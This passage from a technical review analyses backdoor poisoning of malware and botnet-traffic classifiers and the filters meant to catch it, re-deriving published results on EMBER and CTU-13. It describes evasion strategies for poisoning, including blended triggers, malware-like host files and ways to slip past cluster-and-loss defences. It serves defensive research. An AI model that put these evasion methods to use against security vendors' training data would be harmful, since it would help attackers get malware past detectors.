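Khaddaj and colleagues take their examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats, which could plausibly appear in a photograph, onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model then tended to call other things cats when a hat appeared. They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make a model answer "tennis ball" even when nobody had altered the training data. They conclude that no method can separate triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. The isolation forest depends on the assumption that planted files have rare values, which a blended trigger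 violates by definition.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. This assumption is appealing because it is tied to the damage an attack does. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could have used that one instead. Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. For one illustration with small images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their detection algorithm uses an approximation that requires less computation.

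The assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature could also fail because of benign software. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more picture of it helps the model a lot. A small family of laboratory drivers might be strong in the same way, and a filter that removed the strongest feature could delete the whole family. A blended trigger would also be weaker per file than a rare one.

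### How many clean files did the forest remove?

Utomo and colleagues report poison recall but no false-removal rate. They kept the counts of removed files with their experimental records and left them out of the paper. They also don't specify whether the 1% poison rate and the 2% budget are percentages of all files or only of the benign ones.

The poison was almost certainly 1% of the whole training set, or about 2% of the benign class, because one of the printed recalls on EMBER 2018 is 0.04%. At 1% of the whole set, each run would have 1,200 planted files, and removing a single file over two runs would give an average recall of 0.04%. At 1% of the benign half, each run would have 600 planted files, and removing a single file would give an average of 0.06% over three runs or 0.08% over two.

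The same arithmetic suggests that the tables average two runs, not the three reported in the paper. Over three runs of 1,200 files each, removing one file would give a recall of 0.03% and removing two would give 0.06%. The other recalls and their standard deviations, on both datasets, also fit two runs. This makes the less stable results less reliable than they look. For example, one blended trigger on EMBER2024 had a mean attack success rate of 72% in malware-like hosts, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. For two runs, that means about 85% in one and 60% in the other.

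The budget then limits the number of false removals. On EMBER 2018, 2% of the benign class is 1,200 files, exactly the number planted. If that was the budget, a recall of 100% means the forest ranked every planted file above every clean one and removed no clean files. If the budget was 2% of the whole set, the forest removed 2,400 files, of which at most 1,200 were clean and benign. The false-removal rate for the rare-value triggers was therefore between 0 and 2%. Either rate is good, and better than that of the 2020 forest with its default settings.

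For the blended triggers, almost none of the files the forest removed were poisoned, and it may have removed up to about 4% of the clean benign files. Removing 2% of files at random would have caught about 24 of the 1,200 poisoned files per run on EMBER 2018. With either blended trigger, the forest caught no poisoned files in malware-like hosts. It must have scored those files as more ordinary than the typical benign program, so removing moderately more files probably wouldn't have helped.

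A larger budget might work better against intermediate triggers. The recalls of 10% and 29% on EMBER2024 correspond to lifts of at least 2.7 and 8, even if every other removed file was clean and benign. The planted files were evidently concentrated towards the top of the ranking, but most ranked too low to be removed. The paper reports recall at only one budget, so it is unknown how many clean files a vendor would have to discard to remove them.

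The budget was also unusually well matched to the amount of poison. It equals the poisoned share of the benign class, or at most twice the number of planted files, and a vendor with a real feed doesn't know how many files were planted. With a tenth as much poison, the same budget would remove at least nine clean or malicious files for every planted one, even with a perfect ranking.

The paper reports attack success rates only for the model before filtering, not after retraining on the data the filters left. Where the forest removed about 10% of the 2,080 poisoned files on EMBER2024, about 1,865 remained, which would probably leave the backdoor largely intact after retraining.

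The researchers also changed only rows of numbers, not real programs. When Severi and colleagues altered Windows files in 2020, they estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the benign files, and most of the failures were files already larger than the size the trigger required. A real attacker may therefore have fewer malware-like files in which to plant the trigger than this experiment allowed. Changing one property of a program can also change others, which might make a planted file easier to find or spoil the trigger.

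### HDBSCAN without its false removals

Utomo and colleagues ran the other two filters mainly to check whether the pattern was specific to the isolation forest, and they report those results only as ranges for malware-like hosts. HDBSCAN caught 64–77% of the files with rare-value triggers and 26–44% of those with intermediate-value triggers.

The first range may be close to the most the filter could achieve. The filter's minimum keep probability is 0.2, which presumably gives every file at least a one-in-five chance of staying in the data. If so, average recall couldn't go much above 80% even if all the planted files ended up in one suspicious cluster.

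The second range is almost impossible to interpret without the number of false removals. HDBSCAN has no fixed limit on how many samples it removes, and in the 2020 experiments it removed between a third and a half of the benign class. Random deletion on that scale would also catch 26–44% of the poison. The 2026 settings were different, for example limiting clusters to 10% of the data, so the filter may have been more selective. The drop from rare-value to intermediate triggers suggests that it detected some signal from the rarer values.

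### Why did spectral signatures work this time?

Spectral signatures caught 58.7–97.7% of the files with rare-value triggers in 2026. In the 2020 experiments, it caught 15–16% with a removal budget of 15%, about what random removal would catch. Neither luck nor a generous budget explains the 2026 result. Even if the filter removed 2,400 files from EMBER 2018 and all the unpoisoned ones were benign, a recall of 58.7% would be about 20 times what random removal would catch.

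The 2026 filter found most of the rare-value poison using selected and standardised features, for a detector made of trees. This casts doubt on Severi and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that the image filters are ineffective outside a model's representation space. However, the filter caught only 0.8–9.8% of the poison with intermediate triggers, so the conclusion may still hold for those triggers.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

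| | 2020 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Data | First edition of EMBER, 600,000 files | EMBER 2018, 120,000 files; EMBER2024, 208,000 files |
| Columns searched | 32 of 2,351 | 32 of 2,381 or 2,568 |
| Scaling | Between −1 and 1 in one account, not mentioned in others | Standardised |
| Removal budget | 15% of the benign class | 2% |
| Host files | Not selected for resembling malware | Malware-like, for the published spectral results |

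The smaller removal budget can't explain the improvement, because with the same ranking, a filter that removes 2% of the files can never catch more poison than one that removes 15%. Both studies poisoned the same share of the benign class, about 2%.

The choice of columns could explain some of the difference, since each team chose its own 32 and the later list may have contained more of the trigger. Utomo and colleagues also call their filter's input "hybrid features" without defining the term, so it may have differed from the 2020 input in more than scale.

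The use of malware-like hosts is another possible explanation. If those files resemble one another in the selected columns, they already sit away from the class average, and the trigger moves them further as a group. The paper gives no spectral results for random hosts, which would have shown how much this contributed.

Scaling is the most plausible cause, because a rare value in a standardised column can have a large effect on the top direction. In the earlier example, with 8 trigger columns among the 32, a shift of one standard deviation in each gave the poison a variance of only about 0.16. If the trigger shifts each column by ten standard deviations of the clean files, the poison contributes about 5.3 of a total variance of 32, and only a large group of closely related clean columns could outrank it as the top direction. This is also consistent with the collapse in recall for the intermediate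 triggers, whose values are presumably less extreme. Scaling long-tailed columns to a range from −1 to 1 does not guarantee that a rare value will have a large effect.

Standardising also centres every column on its mean, which the method of Tran and colleagues requires. The 2020 description doesn't mention centring, but the researchers may well have done it, since they say they followed the original paper in computing the scores. Without centring, the top direction can reflect the class average instead of the differences between files.

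Theoretical work supports the idea that rescaling alone can decide the outcome. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which concerns models trained jointly by many devices, constructs a case in which the filter succeeds with SPECTRE's outlier-resistant whitening. On the same data, the filter doesn't reduce the poisoned share with ordinary whitening or with none. But this is a constructed case about whitening learned representations, so it doesn't establish what happened in 32 columns of EMBER.

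A direct test would take little compute, because the filter needs no new model once the 32 columns are fixed. Researchers could run spectral signatures on the same columns of the poisoned data from the 2020 experiments three times, with the original values, with values scaled to between −1 and 1, and with standardised values. All three versions should be centred first, and a fourth run without centring would show whether that step matters. Recording recall at both 2% and 15% would account for the different budgets. If only the standardised version found the rare-value triggers, scaling would be the cause.

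If all three versions stayed near chance, the next step would be to plant the same triggers in malware-like hosts and then swap the two studies' column lists. The test should also use several different sets of host files, because the six spectral runs of 2020 probably shared one set and so were fewer than six independent tests.

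## Can clustering combined with loss scoring do better, and at what cost?

Clustering alone can't distinguish a dense group of planted files from the many versions of one popular installer, and an isolation forest misses planted files whose values are common. In 2024, Severi and colleagues proposed a defence that clusters the benign class and then scores each cluster by how well a separate model predicts its labels. They tested it on EMBER and on CTU-13, the botnet traffic in which the image filters had found almost none of the poison. Their shorter 2025 version covers only the traffic data.

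### How the defence builds a clean training set

The procedure starts from one part of the benign class and extends it in rounds:

1. Train a single decision tree on the data and rank the features by how much their splits reduce entropy, which here means uncertainty about a sample's label. Keep the top 16 features for EMBER, or the top 4 of about 1,100 for CTU-13.
2. Cluster the benign samples on those features with OPTICS, a density-based method.
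3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean. Combine it with all the malicious samples and train a model.
4. Compute this model's average loss on each of the other clusters.
5. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, retrain, and score the remaining clusters again. On CTU-13, each round adds 5% of the clusters.
6. Stop when the clean set holds 80% of the clusters. Discard the rest, or overwrite their most important features, and train the final detector.

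OPTICS repeatedly visits the sample that is easiest to reach from those already visited and records the distance. A run of short distances marks a cluster. The defender doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and the method can find both tight and loose ones.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If the model gives a benign sample a probability *p* of being malware, the usual loss is −ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.02 when *p* is 2% and 0.51 when *p* is 40%.

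The defence doesn't need a hidden layer, because the clustering uses the original features and the scoring uses only the model's predictions. It therefore works with boosted trees as well as neural networks. It also doesn't need trusted files, because it assumes the largest cluster is clean. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker has planted 1% of the data and ordinary software forms some large clusters. But if the benign class broke up into many small clusters, the planted files could form the largest one. The first model would then learn the backdoor, and the defence would use the planted files as its standard for clean data.

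The extra training is manageable for small models. Going from one cluster to 80% of them in steps of 5% takes about sixteen rounds, whereas adding clusters one at a time could take hundreds. Severi and colleagues list nested training, which sanitises the data with an ensemble of models, as an alternative that takes more computation.

### Why loss differs from an anomaly score

An isolation forest measures how unusual a file is, while the loss measures whether a model trained on the malware and some ordinary benign software would classify the file as benign. Five invented clusters show where the two measures disagree.

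| Cluster | Unusual values? | Average probability of malware | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common installers | No | 1% | 0.01 |
| Very large signed installers | Yes | 2% | 0.02 |
| Files with a blended trigger | No | 3% | 0.03 |
| Laboratory drivers | Yes | 30% | 0.36 |
| Files with a rare-value trigger | Yes | 40% | 0.51 |

An isolation forest might remove the very large installers, but the loss-based defence keeps them because nothing about them suggests malware. If the defence keeps four of the five clusters, it discards only the rare-value poison. It narrowly keeps the drivers and keeps the blended poison by a wide margin.

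The scoring resembles the retraining test in activation clustering, but that test is likely to fail on clean-label poison because the planted files are benign. Ranking the clusters by loss is less demanding, because a planted cluster can have a higher loss than 80% of the others even if the model classifies nearly all of its files as benign.

In their 2020 experiments, Severi and colleagues found that a clean EmberNN often failed almost completely to recognise benign files that carried a rare-value trigger. With a blended trigger, its accuracy on the planted files barely changed. Misclassified files have a higher loss, so loss should be a strong signal for rare-value triggers, at least on that network, and a weak one for blended triggers.

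The choice of host files could help the defender, because the malware-like hosts that make an attack strongest should also have a higher loss to begin with. But clean malware-like files have a high loss too, so the defence will discard them along with the poison.

With a fixed threshold of 80%, the method always discards a fifth of the clusters, even when there is no poison. These clusters contain the benign programs that a detector is most likely to mistake for malware, and a vendor needs to keep those files more than most others.

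### Results on EMBER

In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues ran the EMBER test with LightGBM on 10% of the data and averaged two runs. Attack success rates ranged from 24.5% to 98.7% before the defence. Discarding the high-loss clusters lowered them to between 6% and 21%, with a false-positive rate near 2% and an F1 score near 98.2%.

This is a large improvement against the strongest attacks, although 21% of triggered malware still gets through. For rare-value triggers, the isolation forest on selected features did better in 2020. Some of the remaining attacks may succeed without the poison, since some triggers also fool a clean model, and no filter on the training data can fix that.

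Working out how much of the 2% false-positive rate comes from the defence would require the same model's rate without it. The attack probably didn't raise the rate much, since poisoning barely changed LightGBM's false-positive rate in 2020, but the small training set might have. On a test set split evenly between benign and malicious files, like EMBER's, these results mean the detector caught about 98.4% of the malware and classified about 98.2% of all files correctly.

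The unfiltered LightGBM models that Utomo and colleagues trained on a fifth of EMBER 2018 had accuracies of 97.6–98.0%, so their false-positive and false-negative rates averaged 2.0–2.4%. By that comparison, the filter did little harm. However, EMBER 2018 may be harder to classify than the data in the 2024 test. Severi and colleagues' clean EmberNN, trained on the full training set of EMBER's first edition, was 99.11% accurate, so its false-positive rate was at most 1.8%. LightGBM did slightly worse. The right baseline is an undefended LightGBM trained on the same 10% of the data.

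A false-positive rate of 2% would be twenty times the acceptable limit for many malware detectors, so a vendor would raise the detection threshold until the rate fell below 0.1%. If the defence has removed the benign files that most resemble malware, the vendor may have to raise the threshold further and so miss more malware. An F1 score at the ordinary threshold doesn't measure these additional misses.

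The 2024 paper also has a variant that uses changes in loss, and its tests include blended triggers. Changes could carry information that a single loss value lacks. If one planted cluster enters the clean set by mistake, the next model learns the trigger, and the loss on other planted clusters should drop suddenly. But this drop is only noticeable if the loss was high enough to begin with, and a loss that starts at 0.03 can't fall much. Clean files can show the same drop, for instance when the first cluster of drivers enters the clean set and makes the other drivers easier to predict.

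### Traffic data and the cost to the network

The CTU-13 tests used two kinds of trigger, both introduced in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023). The full trigger inserts a run of network connections that gives the important features the attacker's values. The generated trigger uses connections whose fields fit together as they do in real traffic, which makes it closer to a blended trigger. The paper compared the poisoned training data with the clean data field by field. For both triggers, the average difference was smaller than the difference between the clean training and test traffic, and it was smaller still for the generated trigger. An isolation forest trained on clean traffic barely detected either trigger.

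The next table gives the share of poisoned samples that the cluster-and-loss defence left in the training set, averaged over ten runs. "Trees" means gradient-boosted trees.

| Poison rate | Trees, full trigger: poison left | Network, full trigger: poison left | Network: F1 | Network: false-positive rate | Trees, generated trigger: poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00% | 11.0% | 48.2% | 1.45% | 31.0% |
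| 0.5% | 2.72% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 1.62% | 49.6% |
| 1% | 0.62% | 13.9% | 52.3% | 1.30% | 48.6% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 1.36% | 38.5% |
| 5% | 0.03% | 20.5% | 64.6% | 0.83% | 65.4% |

With boosted trees, the defence removed at least 97% of the full-trigger poison at every poisoning rate. The image filters did far worse on the same attack and data, though they ran on a neural network. With a neural network, the defence still removed 68–89% of the poison, but the resulting detector was barely usable.

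*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* reports F1 scores of 92.7% for the undefended network and 95.9% for the undefended trees. Poisoning alone lowered these scores by less than 4 percentage points on average, so it can't explain a fall to 46–65%.

False alarms can account for nearly all of the drop in F1. Both undefended models were 99.9% accurate. That accuracy, with their precision and recall, implies that botnet traffic made up only about 1% of the test samples and that the network's false-positive rate was around 0.02–0.03%. After the defence, the rate was 0.83–1.62%, several dozen times as high. At 1.45%, false alarms outnumber real botnet samples, so F1 falls to about one half even if the network detects as much botnet traffic as before.

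The defence had probably removed some kinds of ordinary traffic, so the network didn't learn to classify them as benign. The tables don't list the share of clean samples removed. The threshold doesn't determine it, because 20% of the clusters can hold much more or less than 20% of the samples. The share is more likely to be below 20%, since the defence always keeps the largest cluster.

The reason the trees coped so much better is less clear, but it may be partly that the scoring depends on the type of model. If a network's losses separate the clusters less well, the filter will keep more poison and discard more useful traffic. A vendor could test this by using boosted trees to choose the clusters and then training the network on what remains.

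The generated trigger got past the trees much more often, leaving 31–65% of its poison in the data. Severi and colleagues argue that this matters less because the trigger is built to be stealthy and its success is limited even when some poison remains. Their earlier results don't fit that argument well. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, the generated trigger succeeded more than 80% of the time against boosted trees once it was in at least 0.5% of the training data. The defence left 65% of the poisoned samples at a 5% poison rate, or about 3.3% of the original training set, and about 0.8% of the set at a 2% rate. Both amounts are above 0.5%, so the attack would likely still work unless the surviving samples are much less effective than the ones removed. The 2025 version doesn't report the attack success rate after filtering for this trigger, which would settle the question.

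### Discarding clusters or overwriting them

Overwriting is meant to reduce the harm of removing clean samples by mistake. The defender keeps each suspicious sample in the training set but replaces only its most important features with values drawn at random from the clean clusters. This removes the trigger if it lies in the replaced features.

On CTU-13, with boosted trees and the full trigger, both options worked.

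| Poison rate | Attack success, undefended | After discarding | After overwriting | F1, discarding | F1, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 87.1% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Severi and colleagues say that overwriting generally gives a higher F1 score than discarding. Its average was higher, at 93.0% against 92.0%, but discarding did better at three of the five poison rates. Overwriting averaged higher because it avoided the two large drops that discarding had at poison rates of 0.1% and 2%. Discarding's scores were higher between those rates, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the drops. They may depend on which harmless clusters fell into the discarded fifth.

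Discarding gave false-positive rates of 0.02–0.21%, and overwriting gave 0.00–0.08%. Both ranges are low for most purposes, but the undefended trees' rate was only a few thousandths of a percent, judging by their precision and recall.

On EMBER, overwriting often failed, and in several of the 2024 paper's tests the attack success rate was higher afterwards than with no defence. With only two runs, some of these increases could be noise, but overwriting could also strengthen a backdoor. It erases only the trigger features on the defender's list. Any others stay in the planted files, which still have benign labels, while the features that would normally explain those labels now hold a random mixture of values. The remaining trigger features may then be what the planted files most consistently share, so the model would rely on them more.

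The difference between the datasets fits this explanation. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* reports that ranking by entropy on CTU-13 usually gave a high score to only one to three features. Overwriting a handful of features can therefore remove most of what makes the trigger work. EMBER has many features with overlapping information, so a list that covers only some of them is more likely to leave a working part of the trigger. Researchers know the trigger, so they could test this directly by overwriting every trigger feature and checking whether the increases disappear.

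### Attackers who know about the defence

Severi and colleagues name four ways an attacker might adapt. They argue that each would be difficult or require substantial resources, but they report no experiments on them.

An attacker could place part of the poison in the largest cluster, which the defence accepts without scoring. The defence's designers consider this hard because the attacker would have to estimate the density of the vendor's data, and they write that no existing attack targets dense regions. Yet the 2020 paper by Severi and colleagues describes its blended triggers as creating planted files "in high-density regions of the legitimate samples". Those triggers don't aim for the largest cluster specifically, but a planted file in any large, ordinary cluster shares that cluster's average loss, and the defence keeps or discards the cluster as a whole. The high survival rate of the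 generated trigger suggests that blending in may be enough to evade the defence.

Another is to use different triggers for different planted samples, so that the poison is spread over many clusters. The model then sees each trigger less often and learns it less well, but boosted trees on CTU-13 need little poison. At a rate of 0.1%, the undefended attack already succeeded about half the time. Splitting the poison wouldn't by itself lower the loss on the resulting clusters, though, so the defence could still rank them last.

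An attacker could also add samples that the clean model predicts badly, filling the discarded fifth so that the defence keeps the planted clusters. Severi and colleagues think this would be easier but would require changing too much of the training set to stay stealthy. How much the attacker must change depends on the clustering, because the threshold counts clusters regardless of size. A vendor could count samples instead, but a few large suspicious clusters would then quickly fill the discarded fifth.

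The attacker's remaining option is to avoid the features on which the defence clusters, as it could also do against an isolation forest on selected features. The planted samples would then be scattered among the clean clusters of their host files. Severi and colleagues expect such an attack to be weaker, and they doubt that an attacker could find enough alterable features outside the defender's list. The CTU-13 attacks don't test this, because they used the eight highest-ranked features. One attack ranked features by entropy in a decision tree, the method the defender uses to choose its four. The other used SHAP values, which spread importance more evenly, and its features may overlap less with the defender's list. The published results average the two attacks. Reporting them separately would give a first indication of how much the defence depends on guessing the attacker's features.
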